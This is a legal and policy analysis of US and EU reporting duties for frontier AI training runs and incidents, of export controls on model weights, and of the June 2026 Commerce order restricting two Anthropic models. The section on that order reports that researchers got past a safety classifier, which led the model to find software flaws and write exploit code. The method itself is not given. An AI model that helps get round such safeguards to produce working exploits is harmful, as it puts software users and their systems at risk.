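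What happens after a report is filed also depends on powers outside the reporting duty, such as the Kill Switch Act's shutdown orders. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer was still training it or using it only internally. Such powers give officials more reason to want early reports and companies more reason to worry about filing them.

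### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

The first American attempt at a reporting duty focused on the beginning of a model's life. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed they intended to. The term meant broadly trained models that had at least tens of billions of weights and could do well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make weapons. The reports had to cover the topics BIS later put into its proposed questions, from security during training to red-teaming. Anyone who acquired a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

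Congress had passed no law on the subject, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act is best known for letting the president direct factories to produce what the armed forces need. It also lets the president demand reports from companies, inspect their records, and study whether American industry can support national defence. Earlier orders had delegated these powers to BIS.

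BIS therefore had to present AI reporting as a matter of defence supply. In its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the bureau pointed out that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance satellites already used AI. It said the government needed to know which models were coming and whether they were reliable and secure enough for military equipment. This reasoning less obviously justifies asking whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. BIS answered that the results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter such dangers. A court might well have accepted this, because the Act's broad definition of national defence includes homeland security and critical infrastructure.

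The order gave the department 90 days to begin. On 26 January 2024, day 88, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. A survey reaches only the companies an agency already knows about. The rule BIS proposed in September would have required every company above the thresholds to report without being contacted first.

Companies would have sent notices on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice would have covered plans for the next six months, so the one in April would have covered plans up to 15 October. Companies would have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, 14 days to complete any answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. BIS described quarterly dates as a compromise between timely information and a predictable schedule for companies, and asked for comments on the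 frequency.

Under the BIS rule, a company that reported a run would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report before it could stop filing. This is a clever feature because officials would have had a reason to call any company that missed a confirmation. Under most reporting laws, officials who hear nothing cannot tell whether a company has no run to report or has forgotten to file.

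The rule would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. A foreign company training a model abroad would not have had to report. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's order that day. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. No final rule followed, and the quarterly notices never began.

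The survey shows that an agency can act quickly when it already has the legal power and knows whom to ask. But as the proposal shows, that power achieves little once a new president no longer wants to use it. BIS had not managed to make the duty permanent in almost 15 months. A duty that has to outlast a change of government therefore needs its own statute. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could send out another survey without asking Congress, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant part of the Act.

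### The deadlines compared

| Measure | Status | Report on a run or model | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Notice within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or knowing that the run will; fuller report before the model goes on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | In force | Public report by release; summary of internal-use risk every three months | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
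| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted | As in California | As in New York |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, June 2026 | Within seven days of finding a dangerous capability | Seven days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, July 2026 | None | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | Public report by release; reports on internal-use risk from large developers | 72 hours |
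| Order of 2 June 2026 | In force, voluntary | Access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners | None |

The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States* that none of the federal bills had become law by late November 2026. Of the measures in the table, only the EU's requires notice of a training run, based on the run's size, before the model is finished. The American measures focus on release and incidents, and Congress seems to be competing with the states to set the shortest deadline for reporting incidents.

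Developers who sign the EU code have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Allowing more time for a death than for a theft makes more sense given what officials can still change. A power cut may be spreading, and thieves may be about to copy the weights again, while a fatal accident may already be over. The other laws would do well to copy this idea, though a death that points to a continuing danger should get the short deadline too. California and New York partly do this with their 24-hour rule.

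The code also addresses the main objection to short deadlines, that companies will file before they understand what happened. Developers send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Some reports would fall due at times that have little to do with a model's life. From 2027, a large developer that operates a frontier model in Illinois must have a disclosure statement on file with the state and renew it every year. A Senate bill from September 2026 would tie reports to military purchasing. Companies bidding for large AI contracts with the Defense Department would submit security information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). They would also have 72 hours to report any acute national security risk. Such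 filings keep officials informed about a company, but the company could complete a whole training run between two of them.

### Thirty days of a fast run

How much the choice matters is easiest to see in a run that doesn't take long. A cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, working at some 40% of their theoretical maximum, sustains roughly 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It passes the EU's threshold after

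10^25 / (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days,

and the American one after ten times as long, about 29 days.

Suppose a company reserves such a cluster on 1 March 2027 for a run well above 10^26 FLOP. Training starts on 20 April and ends 40 days later, on 30 May, after about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. On day 20, the company tests a partly trained copy and finds that it can break into widely used software without help. There is no accident or theft. Staff start using the model in June, and the company releases it in Europe and the United States in September.

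The next table assumes that every bill is law, that the 2024 BIS rule is in force, and that the company is large enough to be covered by all of them. For comparison, it includes a hypothetical rule requiring companies to report each quarter's runs two weeks after the quarter ends.

| Rule | First report about this run | What the authority has on day 30 (20 May) |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking quarterly report | 15 July, day 86 | Nothing |
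| 2024 BIS proposal | 15 April, five days before the start | The notice, and answers about security if BIS sent its questions by 20 April |
| EU AI Act | 15 March, 36 days before the start | The notice, with an estimate of the computation |
| California, New York and Illinois | By release in September | Nothing about this run, though perhaps a summary about older models in internal use |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 17 May, day 27 | A report on the hacking ability, if Commerce has designated the model |
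| AI Kill Switch Act | None without an incident | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | By release in September | The company's entry in a register, but nothing about this run |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Whenever the company offers access | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |

The backward-looking report arrives 46 days after training ends and several weeks after staff start using the model. The EU's notice comes first because the company knew on 1 March that it would pass the threshold. Even if the company claimed it could not be sure until the training run passed 10^25 FLOP, late on 22 April, the notice would be due by 6 May, 24 days before training ends.

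Officials would learn from the notices under BIS's rule and the EU's that the model is coming, but not that it can break into software. Only the AI Incident Reporting Act would give them that information by day 30, and only because the company happened to test an unfinished copy. The bill would not have required that test, so a company that preferred not to know could wait until training was over to test. Early notice of the training run would at least let an official ask when the company planned to test.

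A forward-looking report always arrives earlier than a backward-looking one, provided that the company declares its plans truthfully and has made them by the reporting date. If this company had decided on the run on 16 April, the day after a BIS deadline, its next notice would have been due on 15 July, the same day as the backward-looking report.

Few companies decide only four days in advance to use 100,000 chips, but they may well extend a run that is going better than expected. Suppose the company had planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, on day 26, but decided on day 20 to continue past the American threshold. It could honestly have reported nothing in April, and by July the run would be over. Even then, BIS's draft might not have required the company to report the run. The preamble said that notices would cover the quarter just ended as well as the next six months, but the regulation's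 instructions for the notice mentioned only planned activities.

Both gaps are easy to close. The rule could require companies to report past and planned runs in the same notice, and to send an update within two weeks of any change in plans that would take a run past the threshold. In the example, the update would have been due on 24 May, six days before training ended.

Faster clusters will make even two weeks too long. With four times as much computing power, the company's whole run would take ten days, a third of the 30 days that BIS allowed for answers. A legislature can avoid rewriting its deadlines for each generation of chips by tying them to events as well as numbers of days. It could require the first notice within two weeks of the decision but always before training starts, and the answers about security within 30 days but always before the model first operates software on its own.

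## Whether export reporting should wait until key technologies are identified

A reporting deadline tied to a training run does little to reveal exports, because a company can send a model abroad months or years after training it. Export reporting needs its own rule for when it begins. The obvious candidate, borrowed from export control, is to start after officials have identified the technologies that matter.

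### How an item gets onto the control list

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Officials describe each item in technical terms and give it an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers, the E for technology (rather than equipment or software), and the last three digits for the particular entry. Each entry gives the reasons for the control, and the regulations show which destinations require a licence for those reasons. Items that fall under the regulations but match no entry are classed as EAR99, and companies can send them to most places without a licence. Some other rules depend on who will receive an item or how they will use it, whatever its classification.

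This system suits machine tools, which officials can describe precisely and which will change little in five years. It is harder to apply to new technologies, and Congress wrote a separate procedure for them.

### The 2018 procedure, step by step

The Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018, gives BIS permanent authority for its export rules. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes the Act as part of a larger reform of how the government reviews foreign investment. Section 1758 covers "emerging and foundational technologies" and is codified as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* (U.S. Code, 2021).

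The president must set up a "regular, ongoing" process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and other agencies where appropriate. They look for technologies that are essential to national security and are not covered by existing lists of critical technologies. They draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments, and advice from technical committees.

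The agencies have to weigh how far other countries have developed the technology, how an export control might affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce must establish "appropriate" controls on exporting it. Commerce can decide how strict these are, but it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including arms embargoes such as the one on China. One exception is that Commerce need not require a licence when an American company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers. A developer that sells the same model to everyone might argue that this exception applies.

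Commerce can also impose interim controls, for instance by telling a particular company that it now needs a licence. BIS does this in an is-informed letter, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. But the section applies these controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". On a strict reading, Commerce can therefore impose them before it writes a list entry, but only after it has identified the technology.

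The State Department must then propose the control to the international groups in which governments coordinate their export control lists. If a group has not adopted it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping it as a U.S.-only control.

Section 1758 sets no deadline for the agencies to identify any technologies. Commerce must report its results to Congress at least every 180 days, but it can meet that duty by reporting few results.

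Identification under this procedure is also a serious decision, because it leads to a licence requirement for exports to China and several other countries and to closer review of foreign investment in the companies that make the technology. Officials have good reason to take their time. If a reporting duty has to wait for identification, exporters will not have to provide even basic information until officials are ready to impose a licence requirement.

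### Eight years of trying to list AI

Suppose that in 2018 Congress had required companies to report exports of advanced AI models once BIS had listed such models and exporters had to comply with the listing. The table shows what would have happened.

| Date | Step | Months after the Act | Would model exports have been reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2018 | BIS asks for comments on emerging technologies, including AI | 3 | No |
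| 6 January 2020 | BIS controls one kind of software for analysing satellite images | 17 | No |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced models | 77 | Not yet; compliance due on 15 May |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the rule | 81 | No |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS removes ECCN 4E091 | 99 | No |

The duty would never have applied, even though the entry it depended on was on the books for 22 months.

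BIS's November 2018 request, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), named artificial intelligence as one of 14 broad categories of technology. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), BIS wanted criteria for deciding which technologies were essential to national security, for example because they had uses in weapons, intelligence or terrorism. BIS expected the answers to lead to proposed rules for new list entries.

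The 2020 control was narrow. Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) explains that it applied to software specially designed for training a particular type of neural network to analyse satellite images and similar data. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The control did not cover the language model GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers five months after the control began.

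The January 2025 entry came much closer to describing what people now call a frontier model. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers have not published the weights. A Hogan Lovells alert on JD Supra gives the threshold as 10^26 operations and describes a worldwide licence requirement. An exception would have let developers send the weights without a licence to recipients located and headquartered in 18 allied countries. A related rule extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

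BIS also considered developers who rent American computing power. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told cloud companies to treat helping to train such a model as a warning sign if the customer had its headquarters or parent company in certain foreign countries.

None of this took practical effect. The same rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and that limit provoked the opposition. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) told BIS that the rule was complex and in places impractical. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. Commerce dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, saying the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs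 on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

Little in these objections concerns model weights. The entry for weights seems to have been dropped mainly because BIS had put it in the same rule as a much more contested system for chips.

BIS took another 18 months to formally remove the rule. In the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, enforcement staff had instructions not to apply it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the government as having discarded the rule before it had a replacement. The replacement rule dealt with chips and rented computing power. Since 19 November 2026, the control list has had no entry for model weights.

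The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised Commerce for the delay before any of this happened. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*, the Commission complained that the department had asked for comments on both emerging and foundational technologies but had still not put the 2018 law into effect. The complaint is fair about the lists Congress had in mind, though BIS had by then used an older, temporary category to control the satellite software.

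The government also had reasons for caution. When BIS asked for comments in 2018, nobody had yet evaluated the technologies for their effect on national security. The Act requires agencies to consider whether a control would hold back American developers, and a hasty control-list entry for "machine learning" could have required licences to export even spam filters.

### The case for a list first

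The best argument for waiting is that with a list, exporters would know what they have to report. A company could compare its product with the entries and, if none matched, ship without reporting. If the duty covered "advanced AI" with no list, each company's lawyers would have to guess what counted, and cautious ones would report everything.

However, a clear definition is what helps the exporter, and officials can write one without going through the 2018 procedure. ECCN 4E091 consisted mainly of a description of closed-weight models and a threshold of 10^26 training operations. A legislature could put the same words in a reporting law, much as California did for its own rules.

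Listing also gives exporters less certainty than it seems to. From May 2025 to November 2026, weights were on the list, but officials had announced that they would ignore the entry. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during this period which parts of the January 2025 rule remained valid. Advanced chips had been on the list for years, yet many companies believed that Chinese firms could rent time on them in third countries as long as the chips themselves stayed out of China. Holland & Knight report that in the November 2026 rule, BIS took the position that an existing control had always applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user. BIS advised companies in violation to disclose this voluntarily.

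Waiting for identification also helps prevent overreach, because officials have to weigh the statutory factors and hear objections. A reporting law should have a comment period as well, but this safeguard matters most when the government is deciding whether to forbid something. A company that wrongly needs a licence may lose the customer, which is worse than losing some staff time and confidentiality by wrongly having to report an export.

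The remaining reason to wait is the possible effect on allies. If only the United States controls a technology, foreign buyers can turn to suppliers elsewhere, and friendly governments may take offence. The European Commission welcomed the end of the January 2025 rule because it would have given dozens of countries "second-tier status". Requiring a notice is less likely to drive away buyers or offend allies, since the customer still gets the model on time. Some customers could still object; a French bank, for example, might not want its name in an American government file. The United States could reduce such objections by agreeing with its allies on a common form, and it could start requiring notices from its own exporters while they negotiate.

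### What officials would need to know

To decide whether to list frontier models, the agencies must judge how well a control would limit the models' spread to other countries. That is difficult without knowing where the models have already gone. Reviews of foreign investments might show who is buying a stake in a developer, but not who has received a copy of its weights. Intelligence agencies might find some transfers, but they are more likely to look at adversaries than at a data centre in an allied country such as Norway.

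Export records can reveal unusual trade patterns, as they did for chips. The *National Law Review* recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand quickly became some of the top importers of the most advanced American AI chips in the early 2020s, ranking far higher than their economies would suggest. Those four countries and Brazil now face the new licence requirement. Nobody could notice a similar pattern for model weights, because a developer can send them over the internet without a customs declaration.

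So a rule that makes reporting wait for identification is circular, much as one that waits for documented harm is, though here only partly. BIS wrote an entry for weights in January 2025 without any register of model exports. It could also have sent the few developers above 10^26 a one-off survey, as it did for training runs in January 2024. Better data on model transfers probably would not have saved the entry, since the chip limits attracted most of the opposition.

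The data would have helped more with the details of the licence requirement. For instance, officials had to choose which countries to exempt without a register showing how many countries developers were sending weights to. If nearly every transfer went to the 18 exempt countries, the requirement would have affected almost nobody.

On balance, waiting until a technology is identified makes sense for a licence but is a poor rule for a notice. A notice needs a precise definition and an opportunity for comment, but not a finding that the technology is essential to national security. The past eight years of effort have failed to turn such a finding into a lasting entry.

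### Existing duties between a list and a licence

Export law already has several arrangements that fall short of the full procedure or soften what follows from it.

BIS created the 0Y521 series in 2012 for items that seem to deserve control but have no permanent entry yet. It placed the satellite software in this series as ECCN 0D521. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020), the temporary classification lasts one year unless BIS moves the item to another entry. Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) adds that BIS can extend it if the government proposes an international control. If BIS neither moves the item nor extends the classification, the item returns to EAR99. BIS extended the satellite control to January 2022.

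The expiry date is the useful part because it lets BIS act early but later requires it to justify the control or drop it. Items in the series need a licence, however, so BIS would have to adapt the idea for reporting. A one-year duty to notify BIS of transfers of frontier model weights would work, if it ended unless BIS renewed it.

Encryption is a closer model in some ways. The US government treated most encryption software as a munition until 1996, then gradually relaxed its controls. Under the current export regulations, companies can ship many encryption products without an individual licence. Before exporting the more sensitive ones, a company must send BIS a technical description and generally wait 30 days. It must also report sales of some of these products twice a year. Companies classify many simpler products themselves and send BIS a list once a year. BIS therefore receives regular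 information about the market without having to approve most sales individually.

The encryption case shows that officials can list a technology without requiring a licence for every export. It is not an example of reporting before identification, because encryption was already listed.

The same is true of computers. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require exporters to report shipments of high-performance computers to certain countries by the end of the following month.

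The chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the newest example. BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. At the 40% efficiency assumed in the earlier examples, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The control therefore applies even to customers whose capacity is far too small to train a frontier model.

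Suppliers file the monthly reports that replace a licence for US-headquartered recipients in five countries, according to the body of Katten's alert. The National Law Review (2026) lists what a report contains: the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, any further end users, the product, its classification and processing performance, the quantity and the date. Reports are due by the first business day of the next month, so a supplier that ships on the last day of a month may have only a day to file.

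| Existing rule | What the exporter files | When | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0Y521 series | Licence application | Before export | Yes |
| Sensitive encryption products | Technical description; for some, sales reports | Before first export; then twice a year | Often not |
| High-performance computers | Shipment report | End of the following month | Depends on the destination |
| Advanced chips to US-headquartered recipients in the five countries | Shipment report | First business day of the following month | Not if the supplier reports |

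All of these rules apply to items that BIS has already described and classified. A duty to report exports of unlisted models would be new in this field. The monthly chip reports would not provide this information, because they do not identify models.

BIS may not be able to create such a duty alone. The 2018 Act lets it demand information to enforce export controls, and makes it unlawful to ignore a reporting requirement in the export regulations. A court might accept these powers as enough for weights, which are technology that a company sends abroad. The legal basis for covering remote access is weaker. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Congress has considered a bill to extend the law to remote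 access but has not passed it, so WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule. A notice that covered foreign customers of a hosted model would invite the same challenge unless a statute authorized it.

### What a notice of a model export would contain

The chip report is a good starting point, but developers should give notice before they transfer weights, not after. BIS can still ask where chips are once a supplier has shipped them, but someone who receives a copy of a model's weights can make more copies in minutes. A report at the end of the month may therefore come too late to be much use.

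Take Halden again, the invented developer whose training run ended in December 2027 after about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. In April 2028, shortly before release, it wants to copy the weights to a data centre in Norway so that European customers get faster answers. A notice due 14 days before the transfer might look like this:

| Item | Halden's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | First version, trained with about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
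| What leaves the country | Complete weights, encrypted, one copy |
| Date | 10 April 2028 (notice filed by 27 March) |
| Recipient and ultimate parent | A Norwegian data centre company, owned by a Danish pension fund |
| Who can open the file | Twelve Halden employees; no one at the data centre |
| Purpose | Answering requests from European customers |
| Further rights | Recipient may not retrain, copy or pass on the weights |
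| Dangerous capabilities | Summary of test results on hacking and biology, or the date when they will be ready |
| Security | How Halden will detect copying, and whom officials can call |

An official would probably learn most from the lines on who can open the file and on further rights. A transfer in which only the developer's own staff can read the weights is much less worrying than a sale to a customer who is allowed to retrain the model, even if both go to the same building.

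Companies also move weights far more often than they find new recipients. Halden might refresh the Norwegian copy every night, and a notice each time would be pointless. BIS already tells exporters, in its instructions for periodic reports, to count the first transfer of a technology to a given recipient as one unit. Model notices could work the same way, with a company filing once for each recipient and again only if the model, the recipient's rights or the people with access change substantially. The 2018 Act already requires people who make statements to Commerce about an export authorisation to correct them when the facts change.

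Reporting requirements for hosted access should be much lighter. A developer with millions of foreign users cannot file a notice for each one, and officials would have no use for the notices. A quarterly list of the countries where the service is available and the names of foreign customers above a certain volume of use would be enough. Foreign employees in the United States present a similar problem, because giving them the model weights could count as a deemed export. A yearly count of foreign staff with access would show officials the scale without requiring a report on each person.

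The notices would be confidential because the 2018 Act bars Commerce from making information in export reports public unless it decides that release is in the national interest, although congressional committees can ask to see it. Confidentiality should make developers more willing to describe their security honestly. As under the 2024 BIS proposal, independent researchers would learn nothing from the notices unless Commerce published totals, such as the number of transfers to each region.

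Halden would not need permission to go ahead on 10 April, but the 14 days would give officials time to send an is-informed letter requiring a licence for the transfer. Supporters will see this as the purpose of early notice, while exporters will object that it amounts to a licence requirement. A law could partly answer that objection by making officials give their reasons in writing and allowing the company a quick appeal.

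### Openly published weights

This kind of notice depends on the exporter knowing who will receive the model. Openly published weights have no specific recipient or single destination, so most of the rows in Halden's form would be left empty or filled in with "anyone".

American export rules generally do not apply to published technology, and ECCN 4E091 covered only closed-weight models. A developer would therefore generally have needed a licence to send one encrypted copy of a covered model to a customer in Brazil, which was not among the 18 exempt countries, while a competitor could have published the weights of a similar model worldwide without a licence.

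The encryption rules offer a partial answer here too. Developers who published encryption source code used to have to email its web address to BIS and the National Security Agency. They did not have to wait for a reply or track downloads. In 2021 BIS dropped the requirement for code that uses standard encryption methods, because the emails had become routine. For frontier models, a similar notice could give the planned date and place of publication, the computation used, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Only the original publisher should have to file it. Otherwise, anyone who downloaded the model and sent it to a colleague abroad would have to file one too.

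An email on the day of publication would come too late to change anything, but a mandatory one-month wait before publishing is more legally delicate in the United States than a report about a shipment. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, that licensing the export of encryption source code violated the freedom of speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the point remains unsettled. A notice requirement is easier to defend than a licensing requirement, and it is unclear whether a file of numbers that no human can read counts as speech.

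Published models also weaken the case for notices about closed ones, because officials gain little from knowing that a company has sent a closed model to Norway if anyone can download a more capable one. The reporting duty should therefore exempt closed models that are clearly behind the best published ones. If a foreign developer such as DeepSeek publishes the best open model, no American notice will cover it, but its release will still change which American exports are worth reporting.

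## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models without first putting them, or anything in them, on a control list. It acted three days after their release, on evidence it did not publish, and withdrew the restriction 18 days later. Although the order imposed a licence requirement rather than a reporting duty, it was the first time the US government had used export law to cut off access to an AI model, and it gives some idea of how an earlier report might have changed officials' response.

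### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange and blocked anything that looked dangerous. Anthropic made them block many harmless requests too, so that someone who slipped past them would probably still not reach anything harmful. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out.

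Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the US government had also approved the release.

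Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around one of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

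At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to give either model to any foreign person, meaning anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

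Over the following weekend, more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority.

Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government had decided whom to trust with it.

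On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

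The third letter did list Anthropic's promises. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The licence requirement thus became something close to a reporting duty, though one that applies to a single company under a private letter.

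### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's first legal basis was the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. On a strict reading, the power applies only after the Act's process for identifying those technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed Commerce to skip it.

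S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review. He said none was required because is-informed letters do not go through the same process as licence applications. That reasoning may be sound for an ordinary is-informed letter, but it is weaker for one that also relies on the emerging-technology power, since the 2018 Act calls for several agencies to take part in identifying such technologies.

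The second ground was a rule that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for this fear. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. A risk from Chinese military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a programmer in Canada. The government could reply that Anthropic could not tell such users apart, so an order limited to a few countries would have been easy to evade, but Lutnick did not make that argument in the letter.

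It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology" in the legal sense. The Act defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified that item. Even the abandoned 2025 list entry covered only a model's weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, adds that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software. Anthropic might have been able to use that exemption for a product it had offered to the general public.

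The form of the order was less unusual. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains, Commerce fairly regularly sends chip companies private letters about particular Chinese customers, often before it publishes a broader rule. But it had not used such a letter to cover customers everywhere before.

### Whether using a model is an export

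Copying a model's weights to a server abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. Giving them to a foreign employee in the United States is probably a "release" of technology, which makes it a deemed export. If Lutnick had restricted only the weights, the order would have had a fairly strong legal basis, but it would have affected almost none of Anthropic's customers, who never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that such an order might also have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguard.

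For ordinary users, the dispute is over whether an answer from the model counts as a release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release must reveal the underlying technology. Seeing an item briefly may not be enough, and potential access to it is not enough. By that standard, using Fable 5 reveals no more of its design than using a search engine reveals of the search company's code.

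BIS's advice on cloud computing, in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, supports the same conclusion. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a software licence key or controlled technology. Companies relied on these opinions to build their businesses, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency may change its interpretation of a rule, but courts normally expect it to explain why.

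The government's best argument is based on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copied some of its models' abilities this way. If a competitor can reproduce much of what a model can do by collecting enough of its answers, access to the model starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology.

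The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. With effort, an engineer can reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a release either. The comparison is good but not conclusive, because the exclusion was written with ordinary programs in mind.

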